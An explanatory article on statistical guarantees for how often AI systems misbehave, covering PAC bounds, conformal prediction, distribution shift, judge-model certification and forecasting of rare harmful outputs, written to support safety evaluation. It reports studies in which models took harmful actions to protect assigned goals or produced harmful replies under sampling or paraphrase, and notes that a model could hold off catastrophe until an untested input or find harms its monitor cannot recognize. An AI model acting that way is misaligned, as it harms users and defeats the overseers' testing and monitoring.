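# Statistical guarantees on AI behavior and how they fail in new situations

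## What does it mean to guarantee how often an AI misbehaves?

A statistical guarantee on AI behavior is a mathematically proven limit on how often a system does something unwanted. To get one, testers run the system on a sample of tasks, count the failures, and use a theorem to convert the count into a limit on the failure rate for later tasks. They don't need to understand how the system works internally. Every such theorem has conditions, and the most troublesome one is about where the later tasks come from.

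The theorems belong to three lines of research. The oldest, now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant asked when a program can learn to recognize a concept from examples, and required only that the result be very likely to be nearly right. In the 1990s Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The youngest is high-confidence off-policy evaluation. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used records from one decision rule (a "policy") to compute a lower confidence bound on how well a different policy would do, without running it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the same three researchers let the user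 choose a performance floor and a probability δ, and proved that their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ.

### A predecessor and its successor

Suppose a developer has an AI agent that handles office and software tasks for customers. The developer has trained a successor to the current model and wants to know whether it behaves worse than this predecessor. Testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from customer requests, run both models on them, and label each run acceptable or unacceptable. If the successor passes, it will handle a million tasks a day.

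The developer wants to limit the successor's behavior rate, which is the probability that a system shows a specified behavior on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The rate is therefore defined for a particular model and a particular distribution. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that in one test environment, 76.8% of runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0% of those runs were harmful, giving a harmful-action rate of 45.3%. Under another version of the test conditions, the share of runs that ended in either outcome was 18.3 percentage points lower, and the harmful share of those runs was 15.6 points lower. The drop in the harmful share held for the conflicts in the test but may not hold for other goals and harms.

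The 3,000 labelled runs are the developer's calibration data, meaning labelled examples held out to set a threshold or a bound. The guarantee depends on holding them out. If the developer trains several candidates, scores them all on the same 3,000 tasks and ships the best, part of its score is luck. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise on why the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds when an analyst picks between two models by their error on the calibration set. Some bounds account for the choice in advance. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives such a bound for language models that oversee the safety of other models' output. It covers every judge in a finite family at once, so a developer may choose among them after seeing the data.

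Most guarantees also assume that the data are i.i.d., which means that each task comes independently from one fixed distribution. Conformal prediction needs only a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the data does not change their joint distribution. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) illustrates this with a bag of data. Suppose four tasks took the agent 1, 2, 1 and 5 attempts, and an observer sees the four numbers in a bag without their order. Under exchangeability, the last task is equally likely to be any of the four, so it took five attempts with probability one quarter and one attempt with probability one half. If the testers always ran the hardest task last, the data would not be exchangeable, and an observer who knew this would expect the last task to have taken five attempts.

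Exchangeable results can still depend on each other. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, two yes-or-no results are both "yes" with probability 1/8, both "no" with probability 1/8, and "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes" with probability 3/8 each. The results are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged, but a "yes" in the first position lowers the chance of a "yes" in the second from 1/2 to 1/4.

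### Reading a PAC statement

A PAC guarantee contains two small numbers. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the behavior rate is at most ε:

P(behavior rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

If the successor completes all 3,000 tasks without a failure, the developer can set ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%. ε limits the failure rate, but at a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% still allows a thousand failures daily. δ is the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. A model whose true failure rate is just above 0.1% will pass all 3,000 sampled tasks about one time in twenty. When that happens, the limit is wrong on every day of deployment, not just one day in twenty.

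The 95% confidence level refers to the random sampling of test cases, since a model's rate of misbehavior is fixed but unknown. A clean test therefore doesn't mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being safe. A developer who reports the bound for every model tested, however many failures each test finds, will in the long run be wrong about at most one model in twenty. That assurance is lost if the developer publishes only the clean results, because they include a disproportionate share of models that passed by luck. Valiant used a single parameter h to set both the maximum error, 1/h, and the minimum probability of staying within it, 1 − 1/h, and remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise.

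PAC statements of this kind need i.i.d. data, and exchangeability is too weak for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the sample has to converge to the true distribution as it grows, which exchangeable data need not do. For example, suppose an agent runs 1,000 tasks in random order and fails exactly 100 of them. The last task has a 10% chance of being a failure, so a guarantee about the average holds. But the first 999 results determine the last one, because if they contain only 99 failures, the last task must be the 100th. This happens 10% of the time, so a guarantee that the failure rate from then on is at most 20% can't hold with 95% confidence. If the 999 results were i.i.d. with about 100 failures, they would easily support that guarantee.

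Statisticians call many of these guarantees distribution-free, meaning that they are valid whatever the data distribution is, provided that test and deployment data share it. Valiant used the example of an urn that holds a great many marbles of S types. His formula 2h(S + ln h), with h = 100, gives an upper limit on the number of draws needed to be 99% confident of having seen the types that make up all but 1% of the urn. For ten types, the limit is 2,921 draws, close to the size of the developer's test. This limit holds for any proportions of the ten types, but the resulting guarantee applies only to the urn from which the marbles were drawn.

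In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured how prediction intervals perform when the test data differ from the data used to build them. They predicted the noise that aircraft wing sections make, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On test data from the same source, the intervals did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test data so that some operating conditions appeared more often, the figure fell to 82.2%.

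Changes far smaller than a new customer base can void a certificate. The certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* holds only while the overseen model's weights, procedure for choosing words, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and distribution of user prompts stay the same. A developer who certified a judge on one model's output has to certify it again when a new model replaces that one.

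### What an average can hide

The behavior rate is an average over inputs. Suppose one task in a thousand asks the agent to merge customer records that mix two date formats, and the successor corrupts the records every time but behaves well on everything else. Its behavior rate is 0.1%, which satisfies the limit, but the rate is 100% for a customer with such records. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could be right for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

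A limit of ε on the average failure rate also limits the failure rate within large groups of tasks. If a group makes up a share g of all tasks, its failure rate cannot exceed ε/g, since otherwise its failures alone would push the average past ε. With ε = 0.1%, the AI can fail on at most 1% of the tasks in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, but it could fail on every task in a group that makes up a thousandth. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, essentially no method can guarantee coverage within every group above a certain size more efficiently than by tightening the overall guarantee, unless one assumes something about the distribution. Guaranteeing 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population therefore requires intervals about as wide as those with 99.5% coverage overall.

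A guarantee for each separate input is harder still. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of turning up, a method that guarantees this for every distribution must return useless answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by taking any distribution of tasks and mixing in, with tiny probability, one task whose true answer is bizarre. A sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss the added task, so the analyst has the same data with or without it. A method that guarantees a right answer at every input must therefore allow for the bizarre answer in both cases. Because the added task could be any input and have any answer, the method must allow for every answer at every input.

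Free-form requests to an AI agent are close to the continuous case. When inputs fall into a few known groups with plenty of data in each, the analyst can avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for each group. For a group with no data, the version of this procedure in Angelopoulos and colleagues returns the set of all possible answers, which is valid but uninformative.

Bounding the risk on one chosen prompt gives a much narrower guarantee. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a tester can run the same prompt many times and count the harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes PAC bounds on the probability that a model gives harmful output to a given prompt. This probability comes from the model's random choices, and the bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts.

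### Kinds of shift, and importance weights

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the testers sampled and the one the system encounters in deployment. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the distribution of the outcome y given the input x. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, customers might start sending the successor more database work, while the successor handles any given database task exactly as it did in the test. Under conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome or calls for a different one. A website the agent uses may change how a button works, or the developer's privacy rules may forbid an export they used to allow. The release of the successor is itself a conditional shift relative to the predecessor's records, even if customers keep sending the same tasks.

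Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a per-input guarantee would survive every covariate shift, since a limit that holds at each input also holds for any mixture of inputs. But the spike argument rules out a useful per-input guarantee, so we can't rely on one to protect against covariate shift in general. A more modest aim is to correct for one particular shift using importance weights. An observation's importance weight is how many times as likely it is under the distribution of interest as under the one sampled.

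Suppose every task an AI receives is either a routine task or a database task. In testing, the AI failed 3 of 2,700 routine tasks and 6 of 300 database tasks, so its raw failure rate was 9 in 3,000, or 0.3%. In deployment, half the tasks will be routine and half will be database tasks.

| Kind of task | Share in test | Share in deployment | Importance weight | Failures in test | Weighted failures |
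|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Database | 10% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 6 | 30 |

The weighted count is 31.7 failures per 3,000 tasks, so the developer should expect a rate of about 1.06%, more than three times the raw figure. Six failures account for nearly all of that estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 1,080 tasks instead of 3,000.

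In the wing-section experiment, the researchers knew the exact weights because they had made the shift themselves, and weighting brought coverage back up to 90.8%. A developer usually has to estimate the weights. The same ratio can compare two models' behavior. If the successor takes an action with probability 0.4 in a situation where the predecessor took it with probability 0.2, each record of that action there gets a weight of 2.

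Weights fail altogether for situations to which the test distribution gives probability zero. The ratio's denominator is then zero, and the sample contains no results from those situations to multiply. A distribution's support is the set of situations to which it gives positive probability, and the theorems on weighting require the deployment distribution to stay within the test distribution's support.

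### Three things people call novel

Nearly every request to an AI agent is worded differently from earlier ones. A guarantee still covers these unseen tasks on average, as long as they come from the same source as the tested ones. Three other kinds of novelty can make it fail.

A situation may be rare under the tested distribution. If one task in ten thousand involves a certain obsolete file system, a sample of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none, and the successor will get about a hundred of them on its first day. Failures on these tasks count toward ε, but because ε limits only the average failure rate, the successor could fail on every one and still meet the limit. A larger test would find the problem, as would oversampling such tasks and weighting the results to correct for it.

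A new situation may also lie outside the support of the test distribution, meaning that it had probability zero when the testers drew their sample. An example is a payment service that launches after the test, with an interface that no request could have mentioned. The limit ε does not apply to it, and testing another million tasks from the same distribution would not help. The developer cannot tell from the sample whether a situation was rare or impossible, because one with probability one in ten thousand and one with probability zero can both be absent from 3,000 tasks.

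The remaining form of shift involves no unusual input. Suppose a customer asks the agent to delete log files older than ninety days, as hundreds of customers did in the test, but a court has since ordered this customer to preserve them. If the order appears in the material the agent reads, the input is new. Otherwise the shift is purely conditional, meaning that the request is familiar but the tested behavior is now wrong. A monitor that compares incoming tasks with the 3,000 test tasks will then find a close match.

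## How much can clean test results prove?

A short calculation gives the 0.1% limit for a successor that completes all 3,000 tasks, assuming that test and deployment tasks are i.i.d. It also gives the number of clean tests that a lower limit would require.

### The rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is p, it completes one task without failing with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the highest rate at which a clean test still has probability δ:

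p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

After n clean tests, for large n, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence 1 − δ is very close to −ln(δ)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 3,000 tasks the formula gives 0.0998%. To certify a rate of one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean tests. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests, while cutting the certified rate tenfold takes ten times as many.

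A model's failure rate also has to be well below the certified limit for the model to have a good chance of passing the test without a failure. If it fails once in 3,000 tasks, a third of the certified limit of 1 in 1,000, that chance is only 37%. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 28,000.

No formula can get a lower limit from the same evidence without reducing confidence. Suppose a method reports a limit of 0.05% after 3,000 clean tests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.06% passes all 3,000 about one time in six, and the reported limit is wrong each time, so the method's confidence is at most 83%. Certifying a lower rate requires more tests or an assumption that doesn't come from the pass and fail results.

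This makes the comparison between the two models rather weak. If the predecessor and the successor both pass cleanly, either could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to 0.1%. The successor may be worse by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand extra failures a day. Running both on the same tasks doesn't help, because both pass every task. Knowing the predecessor's failure rate from long use doesn't help much either. If the predecessor fails on one task in 100,000, a successor that is a hundred times worse still has a 5% chance of a clean test.

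### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson extended the same reasoning to nonzero counts in 1934. After x failures in n tests, the upper limit is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = δ, summed over k from 0 to x

A lower limit comes from the mirror-image equation, with the sum running from x to n. An interval with both ends has to split δ between them. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version, in which the upper end after a clean test is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. For the developer's 3,000 tasks, the figures at 95% confidence are:

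| Failures | Measured rate | Upper limit alone | Two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.001% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 9 | 0.30% | 0.52% | 0.14% to 0.57% |

The intervals are wide because their width depends mostly on the number of failures, which is small. If the predecessor fails 3 tasks and the successor fails 6, the successor looks twice as bad, but its interval runs from 0.07% to 0.43% and overlaps most of the predecessor's.

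Since both models ran the same tasks, the developer can make a better comparison by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the older model's 3 failures and the successor's 6 were all on different tasks. If the models were equally reliable, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed each of those 9 tasks, and the successor would fail 6 or more of them about 25% of the time. The difference is therefore still almost no evidence that the successor is less reliable.

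### Choosing among candidates

When a developer scores 20 candidate successors on the same 3,000 tasks and picks the best, the standard correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The developer computes each candidate's limit at δ/20, or 0.25%, instead of 5%. The chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong is then at most 5%, so the chance that the chosen candidate's limit is wrong is also at most 5%, no matter how the developer chose it.

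The correction raises the limit only modestly. A clean test now gives a limit of −ln(0.0025)/3,000, or 0.2%, instead of 0.1%. With a thousand candidates the limit is 0.33%. But the developer must count every candidate it tested, including those it discarded. The correction also assumes that someone could have listed the candidates in advance. If the developer retrains the successor on the tasks it failed and runs the test again, the new model depends on the test data. The developer then needs either fresh tasks or a bound covering every model the retraining could have produced.

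PAC-Bayes bounds can do the latter. They share δ out unequally, giving most of it to models that are simple to describe. In the plainest version, a model that takes b bits to write down receives a share of 2^(−b), and after n clean tests its limit is

(ln(1/δ) + b ln 2) / n

For an 80-bit description, this limit is 0.02% with 300,000 examples and 7.4% with 792. A million-bit description makes the limit useless with either number of examples.

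*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* applies a sharper formula, which allows for errors in the sample, to judges that classify replies as safe or unsafe. The formula counts only the adjustment learned from the certification data, because the judge's billions of original weights are fixed before anyone sees that data. In one configuration, an adjustment to a judge with 8 billion weights fits into 80 bits, compared with between 0.8 million and 28 million bits for ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights.

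On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled exchanges, the compressed judges received certified error rates between 16.9% and 22.6%, at 95% confidence. The LoRA judges received an uninformative certified error rate of 100%, although their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than those of the compressed judges. A developer who picks the judge with the best certificate will therefore get a somewhat worse judge. In return, the method allows the same labelled data to be used for both training and certification, which matters most when there are only a few hundred labels.

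The certificate covers jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) if they are as common in the sample as in deployment, but it does not cover changes to the overseen model or its prompts. To recertify the same judge for a successor model, the developer has to run the judge once over a labelled sample of that model's output.

### The judge's errors

Every limit so far assumes the labels are correct. Reading 3 million transcripts at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, so in practice a judge model supplies most of the labels, and its errors carry over into the limit.

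Missed failures are a bigger problem than false alarms, because people can review the runs that the judge flags, but the failures it misses stay hidden. The true failure rate is at most the rate at which the judge flags runs plus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If a judge with a certified error rate of 16.9% on the developer's own tasks passes all 3,000 runs, the successor's failure rate is at most 0.1% + 16.9%, or 17%. Confidence in that total drops to 90% because either of the two limits could be wrong. Three million clean verdicts would only lower the total to 16.9%.

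To certify that the judge's misses make up less than 0.1% of all runs, people would have to check 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no misses. That repeats the original test, so without further assumptions the judge saves no labelling.

A developer can reduce the labelling needed by planting known failures among the runs and counting how many the judge catches. If the judge catches at least 90% of failures, a flagged rate of at most 0.1% means a true failure rate of at most 0.11%. If it catches only 10%, the true rate could be 1%. A few hundred planted failures are enough to estimate the catch rate, but only if real failures resemble the planted ones. That assumption is least secure for failures nobody thought of.

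### Bounds for a single prompt

So far each task has produced one observation, pass or fail, but a language model's probabilities provide more information. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete reply gives the exact probability of that reply. A tester with access to these probabilities can therefore add up the chances of particular replies without waiting for them to occur.

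Nazeri and colleagues use this to find a lower limit on the probability of harm for one prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, search the branches most likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. This sum can't exceed the true probability, even if the search is poor, so the limit needs no δ.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of a bomb, and allowed ordinary sampling and a tree search 1,000 generated tokens each. Sampling found nothing harmful, and at one randomness setting its 95% interval for the probability of harm ran from zero to 4.9%. At the same setting, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million. This shows that the model can produce a harmful reply, which the sample could not show, but the upper limit is still about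 80,000 times the lower one. The definition of harm was also crude. A reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so even a refusal that mentioned one would have counted.

A lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives both a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an acceptable reply. Its program starts with the empty reply and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished fragment by every possible next token. An automatic check classifies each completed reply as acceptable or unacceptable. At any moment, the total probability is divided among acceptable replies, unacceptable replies and unfinished fragments. The lower limit is the acceptable share, and the upper limit is that share plus the unfinished share. Whenever the program stops, the probability of a reply that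 passes the automatic check is certain to lie within these limits. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration resolves all fragments above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, which were leaking email addresses, writing insecure code, and continuing toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the model's reply was unacceptable more than 10% of the time. On insecure code, depending on the model, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts stayed undecided because too much probability remained in unresolved fragments.

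Those are statements about individual prompts. To cover a whole distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests wrapped in adversarial instructions, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number they had proved risky. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task are risky, at 95% confidence. The five intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show which model leaks least. The toxicity results do show differences between models. At least 83% of the prompts are risky for three of them, while the proven minimums for the other two are 14% and 26%.

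The rule of three still applies even with exact knowledge of each prompt. If all 300 prompts had turned out safe, up to 1% of the prompts in the distribution could still be risky, since 3/300 is 1%. And a prompt counts as safe here even if up to 10% of the replies to it are unacceptable, which is far more than one in a million.

The method is harder to apply to an office agent. The replies in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of fragments to explore grows quickly with length. An agent's run can take thousands of tokens and depends on what websites and other programs send back, and no one has a list of probabilities for those responses. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which a developer has for its own successor model but a customer usually doesn't.

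Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a judge that reads only this reasoning can miss risky answers. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two such models on the insecure-code task and kept the cases in which the code drafted in the reasoning was acceptable. The final answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Forecasting failures too rare to count

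A developer who can't run 3 million tests may settle for an estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produces a refusal nearly every time may have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. Two queries can both give clean results when tested and still have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities in a sample give some idea of what a larger sample would contain.

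To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. They use a straight line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, in which the tails of many distributions increasingly resemble the tail of the Gumbel distribution.

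Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−4), and the worst in a thousand has 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous size. Extending the fitted line multiplies the exponent by three quarters again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, for the worst query in ten thousand, and about 10^(−1.7), or 2%, for the worst in a hundred thousand.

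Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several models were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 90,000 was to produce that answer. Of these misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sample sizes they used to forecast the worst query, some as small as 100. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but 34% of the forecasts were still too low and would have made a model look safer than it was. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

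The developer's system handles a million tasks a day, about 330 times the size of the test, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tried. A year's traffic is over 100,000 times the size of the test, well outside that range.

The method depends on good estimates of small elicitation probabilities, and getting these by repetition requires many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a tester can miss by checking only a single reply. They sent 313 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small open models. They first collected one reply to each request with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 random replies to each.

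| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. With 1,000 replies per request, it gave harmful answers to more. A test with few replies per request could likewise pick the wrong model as safer when comparing a predecessor with its successor.

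Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 replies every time. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration with importance weights. Their estimates match those from plain repetition but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand.

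Paraphrasing a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most harmful paraphrase. A bound for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

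### Why a forecast is not a guarantee

A 95% confidence limit comes from a theorem that holds for every distribution. The forecasts' 86% success rate was measured on certain substances and models. It could be higher or lower for an office agent's mistakes, and no theorem bounds the difference.

The straight line is the forecast's weak point. Extreme value theory justifies it far enough out in the tail, for distributions of the right kind, but a sample of 900 queries doesn't show that its ten highest scores are far enough out. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A sample of 900 has a 98% chance of missing all such queries, and its scores would then give no sign that they exist. A deployment of 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including at least one. The forecast for the worst elicitation probability might be 2% when the true value is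 100%.

Importance sampling can also miss some harms. Its estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every reply that the original can. But if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm, a few hundred samples will probably contain none of it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, but that check is rough, because 10 harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. They also report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low for anyone to check this way.

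Both methods depend on a judge or a keyword to recognize harm, so the judge's errors affect their results too. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts can cover more queries than counting can, but not more kinds of situation.

A forecast that at least one query in tomorrow's traffic will probably elicit harmful behavior is still a good reason to delay a release, even though it isn't proof. A reassuring forecast deserves less weight, because the errors described above would mostly make a model look safer than it is.

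### Estimating risk from the network itself

A more ambitious idea is to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights, without running the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes this for catastrophic behavior so rare that billions of samples might not contain an example. ARC wants to combine the model with a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, then estimate how often the combined network outputs 1.

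An example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows the appeal. Say the detector outputs 1 only when three separate conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10^(−18). Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The difficult part is establishing independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

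One method in the original proposal tracks a probability distribution through the network layer by layer. It summarizes the values in each layer by their averages and how they vary together, then computes the same summary for the next layer. ARC points out a basic flaw in this method. A network might compute a complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer, compute it again in the next, and output 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 100%. The method loses the connection between the two results, treats them as independent coin flips, and estimates 50%.

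When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the proposal, it reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Later results are better, but for much simpler networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies plain layered networks with random, untrained weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, a refined version of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about the same computation as N samples, it also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N samples would almost certainly include no events that rare.

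Training makes a network useful, but it also creates structure that these methods can't yet follow. According to *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), just matching the accuracy of sampling on one trained network with 432 weights would be "a major research breakthrough". A successor model has billions of weights or more. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that one can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random math problems, but can't predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. The same essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

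Success would remove the need to wait for rare failures, but the developer would still have to specify the input distribution that the estimate covers. ARC concedes in its proposal that an estimate for a fixed distribution may be highly uninformative about how often catastrophes happen in practice, and that a model might avoid causing one until it receives a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce. The estimated rate may also be close to zero for a dangerous model if the model is capable enough to find harmful actions that the detector cannot recognize.

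## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction lets a developer choose an acceptable error rate, then adjusts the system's output to keep errors within that rate on average. It works for any model, even a bad one, because it makes a bad model's output vaguer. Testing alone, by contrast, measures a model's failure rate and puts an upper bound on the true rate.

### Building a prediction set

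Suppose the office agent files each incoming document in one of twelve folders, and the developer wants a short list of folders that includes the right one 95% of the time. The allowed error rate, α, is then 5%. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the simplest method, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's predictions badly. One minus the model's probability for the answer will do.
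2. Take n labelled documents that played no part in training the model or choosing the score, and compute the score of each document's correct folder.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new document, list every folder whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the list includes every folder the model gives a probability of at least 10%. A document with 70% for Contracts, 22% for Invoices and 8% spread over the rest gets a list of Contracts and Invoices, and one with 97% for Contracts gets a list of Contracts only. With fewer than 19 calibration documents, the required rank is higher than n, so the method has to list all twelve folders.

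Any score gives the promised coverage, but a poor one gives long lists of answers. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside for calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every possible answer to every new input, which is infeasible for a large language model.

### The rank argument

To see why the method works, suppose we know the new document's correct folder, so we can score that document too. There are now 100 scores, and we assume for simplicity that no two are equal (ties can only raise coverage).

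1. The list contains the correct folder exactly when the new score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores.
2. That happens exactly when the new score ranks 95th or lower among all 100, counting from the smallest.
3. *Exchangeability enters here:* if the 100 documents are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.
4. The probability of coverage is therefore 95/100.

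For other values of n and α, the same steps give ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α. Only the third step depends on where the documents come from. If new documents are harder than the calibration documents, their scores will tend to rank near the top, and coverage will fall below 95%. Reweighting the scores can correct for some known shifts.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

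The 95% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new document, but the developer calibrates only once and then uses the same threshold for a million documents a day.

For i.i.d. documents, we can calculate how coverage varies between calibration sets. We can replace each score with the fraction of all documents whose correct folder scores lower. If the scores vary continuously, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold's fraction is its true coverage. Coverage is therefore the 95th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution.

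This distribution has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A calibration set has a 44% chance of giving coverage below 95%, and a 2.5% chance of giving coverage below 90%. With coverage below 90%, the lists would omit the right folder for more than 100,000 documents a day instead of the expected 50,000.

PAC prediction sets solve this by using a higher threshold. The developer chooses the threshold's rank among the calibration scores so that coverage falls below 95% for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. With 99 documents and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 98th smallest score. The chance that coverage falls below 95% is then 3.9%. Average coverage rises to 98%, which makes the lists longer. The calculation is the same as Clopper and Pearson's. The threshold excludes the correct folder for one of the 99 documents, and after one failure in 99 tests the upper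 limit on the failure rate is just under 5%.

The PAC threshold becomes less conservative as the sample grows. With 3,000 documents, its average coverage is a little under 96%. The PAC guarantee needs at least 59 documents, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. Statisticians have built sets of this kind, called tolerance regions, since the 1940s. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) applies the idea to networks that classify images and track objects.

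### Choosing which answers to trust

Listing candidates makes sense for twelve folders but not for free-form text, which has too many possible answers. A list also doesn't tell the developer when the agent can safely act alone. Suppose the agent files a document without asking if its list has only one folder, and asks otherwise. The 95% figure does not apply to the documents it files without asking. If they make up half of all documents, up to 10% of them could go to the wrong folder.

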